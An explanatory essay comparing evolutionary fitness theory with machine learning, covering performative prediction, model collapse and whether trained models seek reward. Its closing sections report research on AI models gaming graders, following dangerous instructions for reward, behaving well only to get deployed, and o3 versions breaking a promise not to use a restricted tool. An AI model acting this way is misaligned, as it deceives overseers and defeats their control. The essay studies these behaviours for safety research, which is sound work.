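Most training adjusts a single learner, whereas natural selection changes how common different types are in a population. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport, 2025) matches selection to Bayesian updating, which assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. Each type corresponds to a hypothesis, and its fitness to how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence. A network with one current setting of its weights has no population of types, although a league of agents like AlphaStar's comes closer to having one.

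Training also moves by gradient steps instead of invasions. Each step follows the local slope of the loss or payoff without first testing whether the new model beats the old one, and too large a step can make the model worse. The gradient depends only on nearby models, so the closest biological counterpart is adaptive dynamics with small mutations. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) make this connection explicit in *Disc Game Dynamics*. Both self-play and adaptive dynamics follow the direction in which a slightly changed agent would gain most against the current one. They prove that if this direction and the size of the gain never depend on the opponent, the payoff is a difference of ratings. Their framework covers only symmetric zero-sum games, so it does not apply to ecologies where two types can invade each other.

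The third difference is that machine learning has no crowding to hold average success at zero. The theorem relies on the resident's zero growth to turn a ranking of environments into a ranking of types. On a fixed dataset, a model's loss can fall and stay low. In self-play, a model does score zero against a copy of itself, but only because the game is symmetric. With a refitted reward model, one has to subtract the current model's score from the candidate's to get a zero. The conditions of Gyllenberg and Service are easier to apply to machine learning than the theorem about environments, because they require only a table of which type beats which.

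Nobody appears to have defined or measured a feedback dimension for training. The closest quantity is the rank of the payoff table, roughly the number of coordinates per agent needed to reproduce every payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues use it to judge how complex a game is, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that it gives the number of variables needed to follow an evolving population. But rank depends on the size of the payoffs, not only on their sign as the effective dimension does. The disc game and a game with perfect ratings both have rank two, but only the second has a fixed order of agents.

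Developers could look for feedback more directly by saving the reward model at several stages of training and scoring the same candidate models with each saved copy. If every copy ranks the candidates in the same order, one score is enough to rank those candidates. If the order of two candidates changes, the developers would still need to check whether each outscores the other under the reward model fitted to the other's answers, because only then does each replace the other.

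## Performative prediction: when a model changes its own data

A reward model refitted to a chatbot's answers is one example of a model whose output changes the data that developers later train it on. Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, for example, drivers take it and the road fills up. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

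Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome responds to the published forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will still come true. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 0 percent of the vote cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100 percent cannot be too low, so some forecast in that range must be exactly right.

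### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They describe a model by its adjustable numbers θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. If L(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D, a model θ is performatively stable when

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.

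It is performatively optimal when

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

The two conditions differ only in the data used to evaluate the alternative model. In the first, the deployed model is the resident, D(θ) is the environment it creates, and the alternative is a rare mutant in that environment. A stable model is a best reply to its own environment, so apart from ties it corresponds to an ESS, and retraining on its data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because no other model does better on the data a stable model produces, even if another would do better once deployed.

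The second condition compares alternatives, each on the data it would itself produce. Selection among rare mutants does not, because a mutant lives in the resident's environment and gains nothing from the better conditions its type would create if it were common. So a population of mostly daughters does not evolve, although it could grow faster. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, express the difference in terms of games. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria, where one player commits first and anticipates how the others will respond. Natural selection cannot plan ahead in this way, as a designer can.

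### An example with one shifting number

Suppose a video platform predicts that visitors will watch a video for θ minutes, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. The time visitors actually watch, z, then averages 1 + 0.25θ minutes. Let the loss be ½θ² − zθ. If z averages m, the average loss is lowest at θ = m, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.25θ. Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, approaching 4/3, the value that retraining leaves unchanged.

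To find the optimum, one has to include the model's own effect on z. The loss becomes ½θ² − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2. The table compares three models on two sets of data:

| Model | Loss on data from θ = 4/3 | Loss on data from θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | −0.889 | −1.111 |
| 1.5 | −0.875 | −1.125 |
| 2 | −0.667 | −1.000 |

The optimal model has a lower loss on its own data (−1.000) than the stable model does (−0.889). But it has the highest loss in both columns, so a platform that deployed it and then retrained repeatedly would move to 1.5 and eventually back to 4/3. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, learning (fitting the current data better) and steering (changing the data). Moving from 4/3 to 2 raises the loss on the current data by 0.222, but the resulting change in the data lowers it by 0.333.

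The gain from steering depends on a part of the loss that has no effect on retraining. Half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², differs from the loss in the example only by ½z². The model can't change that term when the data is fixed, so both losses lead to the same retraining and the same stable model. But if the platform used the squared error, it would gain nothing from longer viewing, and the optimum would also be 4/3 as long as the spread of z stayed the same.

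Now compare predictions of 1.2 and 1.45:

| Model | Loss on data from θ = 1.2 (average 1.3) | Loss on data from θ = 1.45 (average 1.3625) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.840 | −0.915 |
| 1.45 | −0.834 | −0.924 |

Each model predicts better than the other on the data it induces, so neither can replace the other, and no fixed score can rank them. This pair is an illustration, not a result from the literature on performative prediction. The model closer to the average of the data always predicts better. On the first model's data, the first model is 0.1 from the average and the second is 0.15. On the second model's data, the distances are 0.1625 for the first model and 0.0875 for the second.

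Only the average changes here, but its effect is not monotone. When it rises from 1.3 to 1.3625, the model at 1.45 goes from losing against the deployed model to being the deployed model, while the model at 1.2 goes from being deployed to losing. The same problem would appear in a pairwise invasibility plot. A candidate beats the deployed model θ if it lies between θ and 2 − 0.5θ, so the plot's second line of zeros has a slope of −½. An optimization principle would require that line to cross the diagonal at a right angle, and it does not.

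### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss as a function of θ. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model shifts by one unit.

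The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, that are a distance d apart. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. At G(θ′), the loss on the data from θ′ has a slope of zero. The data from θ differ from these by at most εd, so on them the slope at G(θ′) is at most βεd. But strong convexity makes the slope at least γ times the distance from the minimum, which is at G(θ). Therefore

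distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × d.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models from any two starting points closer together, so every starting point leads to the same model. In the video example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so after each round the model is a quarter as far from 4/3 as before.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. For predictions between 0 and 2 in the example, the bound is 1 and the actual gap is two thirds.

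Retraining can converge even when the guarantee does not apply. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, in which applicants could change three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. They also tried retraining by single small steps, for which they had proved a stricter threshold. None of the sensitivities they tested met that threshold, but the process still converged when the sensitivity was small and diverged only when it was large.

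Finding the optimum can be hard even when retraining converges. If the average watching time were 1 + 0.75θ, retraining would settle at 4, but the loss after deployment would be −0.25θ² − θ, which keeps falling as θ grows. In 2021 John Miller, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic found conditions under which the loss after deployment has a single minimum. Roughly, any given model's loss on data produced by a model halfway between two others must be no higher than its loss on an even mixture of the data those two produce. The curvature of the loss after deployment is then at least γ − 2εβ, which must also be positive and is 0.5 in the original example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey prints this formula with γ and β interchanged.

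### Beyond the threshold

Retraining can already fail at ε = γ/β. If the average in the video example were 1 + θ, the predictions would rise by 1 every round without end. If it were 1 − θ, because high predictions discourage viewers, the predictions would alternate between 0 and 1, although ½ is stable. No step size helps in the first case, but in the second the platform is only overshooting, and it would reach ½ if it moved halfway towards each new minimum.

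If the range of possible models is bounded, the data respond continuously, and the loss is convex, a stable model still exists under strong feedback, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that just above the threshold, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, as in the video example, though the hard cases have many parameters. The result covers the worst case, so a stable model may be much easier to find in particular systems.

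A stable model may not exist when a small change in the model can make the data jump. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that this can happen whenever people act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence of a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff in Wisconsin.

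Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among the successive models that training produces. They prove that this mixture is nearly stable, however the data depend on the model, if the training method has no regret, meaning that in the long run its average loss is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most ½ and 0 when it is higher. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but retraining on all past outcomes brings them close to ½. Ones and zeros then occur equally often, and no single prediction would have done noticeably better on them. The guarantee holds only for the average over the mixture. For example, a prediction of 0.49 is always followed by a 1, so predicting 1 would have a lower loss on the data that 0.49 produces.

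Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different route, adding a penalty for large predictions. Let a video's watching time average q + bθ, where q is its quality and b the strength of the feedback. With a penalty of size δ, retraining converges if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and it settles at

θ = q/(1 + δ − b).

If b is the same for all videos, this divides every quality by the same number, so the predictions rank videos by quality even when feedback is much stronger than quality. If b differs between videos, the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, a video with q = 1 and b = 0.5 settles at 2, ahead of a better one with q = 1.5 and b = 0. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the right order, since the two videos then settle at 0.67 and 0.75. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty may eliminate the equilibria that designers care about.

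Hardt's model also provides a way to measure feedback. In the original example, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.25. Dividing the second increase (0.25) by the first (1) gives the feedback strength, 0.25. This gives a stable value of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, without further retraining. The method fails if quality or feedback drifts over time.

### Memory, competitors and changing users

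The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, but people may adapt slowly or remember earlier predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in 2022 Brown and colleagues proved convergence for such environments, under a broader definition of sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo's result about mixtures also holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far.

Several learners may also shape the same data, as when competing navigation apps direct traffic on the same roads. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) finds a similar threshold below which simultaneous retraining converges to a single stable combination of models. A firm that anticipated its own effect on traffic might still gain by switching to a different model.

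In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) apply natural selection to users, assuming that groups that receive more accurate predictions grow. If developers train the model only once, the group it serves best takes over. Average accuracy rises although the model has not improved, because the remaining users are easier to predict.

The other groups can disappear even if developers retrain the model. Suppose that developers can choose between two classifiers, one that is 90 percent accurate for the first group and 60 percent for the second, and one with those accuracies reversed. They choose the one that suits the majority, so the majority grows and the minority cannot recover. Either group can exclude the other, as in the driving example. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that ideal retraining, with unlimited data and computing power, cannot stabilize coexistence. Some practical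 imperfections, such as limited data or training on a substitute for accuracy, can stabilize it.

Few studies have measured performative effects in real systems. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21 percent. A platform can therefore affect the clicks it tries to predict, but this figure is not an estimate of ε, so it does not show whether retraining such a system would converge. ε is also hard to measure because strong effects distort the evidence. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and illustrates its results with data on assignments to job training.

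### Training on a model's own output

Language models change their own data when their text ends up in later training sets. Hardt analyses a model that predicts the next word. In each round, a share λ of the training text comes from the current model and the rest is new human text. With unlimited text and perfect training, the difference between the model's word probabilities and the human ones is multiplied by λ each round. If 90 percent of the text is generated, the difference falls to a tenth of its initial size after about 22 rounds. The difference still shrinks to zero if the share of human text declines over time, provided that the human shares from all rounds add up to infinity.

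Keeping all the old text slows this down enormously. If each round adds nine parts of generated text to one part of human text, the difference after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so reducing it to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. They call the decline of models trained on generated data "model collapse", and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of such data can cause it and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as it receives more data. It also cites a complaint that researchers use the term for several different failures.

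These claims conflict less than they seem to. Hardt's equations describe training on unlimited text, which contains every rare word in the right proportion, so a model trained only on its own output stays the same. In a finite sample, rare words can be lost. A word that makes up one in a thousand words is missing from about 37 percent of 1,000-word samples, and a model fitted only to one of those samples may never produce it again. Whether a model has collapsed also depends on the standard of comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition and still approach human text over many rounds.

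Developers can also filter generated data, for example by keeping only programs that pass a test. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments showing that models trained on verified data can do much better than those trained on unverified data, and sometimes better than those trained on the full set of human-written examples. A test that stays the same while the model changes also provides a fixed standard, unlike the model's own output.

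### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

A recommendation system can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads to the second. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

One test by Krueger and colleagues resembles a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds ½ to the current reward but takes 1 from the next, so constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The designers want a learner that considers only the current reward and therefore defects. Ordinary training by small steps produced such learners, but many learners cooperated when they added population-based training, which runs several learners in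 parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

Selection has this effect because each learner has its own copy of the environment and keeps the benefit of changing it. The same would happen in the video example if each model had its own audience. The optimal model would have a loss of −1 and the stable one −0.889, so selection would favour the optimal one. The loss after deployment would then be a fixed score that ranks all models. If both models instead competed on the data of whichever was deployed, the stable one would win. Whether a fixed score exists therefore depends partly on which learner is affected by a change to the environment.

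Krueger and colleagues used this in a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the next occupant gets the benefit. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. Cooperation can also persist without selection. A simple learner that estimated the value of each action kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its previous action was usually the same as its current one, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

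The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and users left if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate. The result shows that developers can change what a system learns to do to its users by changing the training method, even with the same measure of success. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so it does not show how often real services behave this way.

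## When calling a system a maximizer says something

Once a population or a trained model has settled, anyone can find a quantity it maximizes by choosing a function that peaks at the observed outcome. Gyllenberg and colleagues call such functions "totally uninformative".

Any behaviour can be described as maximization in the same way. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent maximizes utility. Even a stone does so if we assign a utility of 1 to lying still. The description fits every possible agent, so no observation can count against it.

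Gyllenberg and colleagues' remedy, one function that predicts the outcome under every constraint, works here too. If we see only an agent's choice from three options, some utility function fits whatever it does. If we also see its choice from each pair, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patterns, and only the six that follow from a ranking fit any utility function. If there are four options and we see its choice from every set of two or more, only 24 of 20,736 patterns fit any utility function. If we write down a utility function without ties in advance, only one pattern fits it.

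The descriptions of the options must also stay fixed. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no utility function over the three options fits its choices. But if "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" count as different options, some utility function will again fit any set of choices. Similarly, a score that depended on the resident as well as the mutant could reproduce any invasion table.

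### Four meanings of fitness maximization

Biologists who say that selection maximizes fitness do name a quantity in advance, but they mean different things by maximizing it. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four claims:

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | MAX-A: an equilibrium is stable exactly when average fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes average fitness up |
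| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: an equilibrium is stable exactly when every organism has the best feasible phenotype for its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably moves the population towards such a point |

The earlier example of two alleles, in which Aa newborns survive best, shows that one of these claims can hold while another fails. The population settles at the mix of alleles that gives the highest average survival under random mating, which agrees with MAX-A. But five in nine newborns have a phenotype worse than the best one, which contradicts MAX-C. The sex ratio shows the reverse, because at equal numbers of males and females no mother can do better, but the population grows more slowly than it could.

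The claims about direction have counterexamples too. Birch cites Moran's 1964 two-gene model, in which average fitness falls as the population evolves. Offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm them. In rock-paper-scissors contests, each winner soon loses to another type, so the population need not approach any best phenotype.

Maximizing ψ differs from all four. In the nest-site model, each successful type has a higher ψ than the last, but the average bird's yearly growth factor returns to 1 every time.

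### Principles meant to hold everywhere

In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher's fundamental theorem, which looks like support for MAX-B, is exactly true if it is read as covering only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each allele kept its present average effect. That part equals the genetic variance that these average effects account for, divided by average fitness, so it is never negative.

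Birch objects that selection itself often changes the average effects. In the two-allele example, replacing an A with an a raises a newborn's chance of survival by 0.10 while a is rare. Once a makes up a third of all copies, the replacement makes no difference on average. Selection therefore also causes part of the change that Fisher's theorem leaves out.

In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen wanted to justify treating individual organisms as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. He proved links between changes in gene frequencies and the solution of an optimization problem. The quantity to maximize is an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average or, in a later version, inclusive fitness, which also covers effects on relatives. Every organism has the best feasible phenotype if and only if there are no fitness differences for selection to act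 on and no feasible phenotype missing from the population would do better. If organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene is associated with fitness.

These results assume no mutation, that parents pass on their genes without bias, that every organism faces the same problem, and that fitness does not depend on how common each type is. Birch reports a proposal to relax the last assumption by counting the population's make-up as part of the environment. The best phenotype may then change from one generation to the next, so we must again ask which type does best in the environment the residents create.

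Birch mainly objects that Grafen's special point need not be an equilibrium. If everyone in the two-allele example is Aa, all have the best phenotype. But half of the next generation is AA or aa, and average survival drops from 0.50 to 0.425. In the stable mixture, many individuals have worse phenotypes. The links also do not show that evolution leads towards the special point.

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose that selection maximizes information. They write the fitness of type s in environmental state e as

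w(s,e) = α(e) × p(e|s),

where p(e|s) is the probability that type s in effect assigns to state e, and α(e) is the same for all types. A type then grows fastest in the long run if its probabilities match the real frequencies of the states. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that selection maximizes the mutual information between population and environment, which measures how much the mix of types reveals about the state of the environment. Their derivation assumes asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, discrete time, no mutation or chance, and an environment whose statistics stay the same.

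In their simplest example, each of two types doubles in its own state of the environment and halves in the other. They conclude that the types' shares come to mirror the frequencies of the states. This is true if each state lasts long enough for the matching type to take over and the other type never quite disappears. But if the state changes at random every generation and suits the first type 70 percent of the time, the ratio of the first type to the second quadruples in 70 percent of generations and falls to a quarter in the rest, so the first type eventually takes over. The population's makeup then no longer varies with the environment, so the mutual information between them is zero.

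Their formula also cannot directly represent a type that does better in every state. The four-young birds multiply 1.25 times as fast as the three-young birds at every level of crowding, but each type's probabilities must add up to 1, so one type's cannot all be a quarter higher than the other's. One could add an imaginary state that never occurs and have the worse type assign some probability to it. But the formula could then fit any finite table of fitnesses, so a good fit would no longer be evidence for it.

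Birch suspects that searching for a universal principle is a mistake and recommends looking for conditional ones. Some organisms come close to maximizing fitness within their feasible options. If this happens only under special conditions, those conditions probably held in these organisms' past, and biologists can look for evidence of them. Birch mentions mating patterns, social interactions, mutation rates and the flexibility of the genetic system.

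The theorem of Metz and colleagues adds an ecological condition to this list. If one score keeps predicting the outcome as the constraints change, environmental feedback probably acts through something close to a single number with a monotone effect. Conditional principles seem more useful because they lead to testable claims like this one about the population's ecology.

### Three claims about a trained model

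Calling a trained AI system a maximizer can also mean three things: that its training has a single numerical objective, that training reaches the maximum of that objective, or that the trained model itself pursues it. If the training conditions do not react to the model, one score ranks all candidate models. This supports the first claim, but it does not establish whether training reaches the maximum or whether the model pursues the objective.

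In a well-known example from a simple video game, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the reward every time, although it was not seeking the coin. A model can also pursue reward without getting it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes models that reason about how someone will judge them. A model may correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that following dangerous instructions will earn the reward.

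Even the claim about the objective needs care, because a reward may not express what the designers want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot must turn the same way at two junctions, and either direction is fine. If left and right earn a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second, then a + c and b + d must both be higher than a + d and b + c. This is impossible, because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d.

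A reward that takes the first turn into account solves the problem, but rewards based on the whole history are much harder to learn because the number of possible histories grows quickly. Bowling and co-workers (2023) set out general conditions under which a reward can express a goal. One is that preferences must be transitive, just as Gyllenberg and Service require invasion to be transitive.

Training also rarely reaches the maximum. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) notes that theorems guaranteeing the best policy assume far more exploration than a real system can do, since a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) think that many language models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never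 happened to try them.

### Whether trained models seek reward

Turner argues that training with rewards does not normally produce a model that seeks reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting away rubbish, training strengthens its habits of spotting and grabbing rubbish, but not necessarily any interest in reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not chiefly aim to do so.

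This is a good argument against assuming that a trained model must seek reward, but it does not show that none will. A language model's earlier training data includes text about rewards and graders, so the model can already produce reasoning about reward, which this stage of training can strengthen. Turner's essay acknowledges this complication but does not analyse it. Simple training methods may also produce a network that makes its own plans, including plans to get reward.

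Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motives that would earn the same maximum reward. An AI might want reward itself. It might have some other long-term aim and behave well so that developers will deploy it. Or it might have a patchwork of habits, each of which earns reward in some of its training tasks. Developers cannot distinguish these AIs by training scores alone, but they could by introducing a new option, such as a credible offer of high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, while an AI that wanted influence after deployment would refuse, because accepting would prompt developers to retrain it. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

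Other researchers measure how strongly a model pursues a goal they have chosen. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model uses its relevant abilities to reach the goal, which separates effort from ability. A model that can count accurately but guesses when counting is one step in a longer task would score badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also changes the environment and examines the model's internal representations. Neither method shows whether a model pursues its training reward when nobody has given it that goal.

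Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test this more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other reads the opposite. Simply stating these preferences in the prompt works less well, because a model may suspect a test. The main measure, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) calls the grader gap, is

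how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it − how often it does so when it believes the grader wants the opposite.

In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can finish the task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
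|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened on average over 14 coding tests, though not equally in all of them. To check the method, the researchers trained copies of another model to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

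This is strong evidence that training can make behaviour depend on beliefs about reward, at least in tasks like these. It does not show how common this is in current models after safety training, and o3 dates from 2025. The evidence on newer models is less direct. For instance, Anthropic's monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8.

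The results also do not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, since a model might seek approval for some other purpose. By Turner's stricter definition, a reward optimizer reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. The promise test does not offer that choice, because the model that breaks its promise also completes the task.
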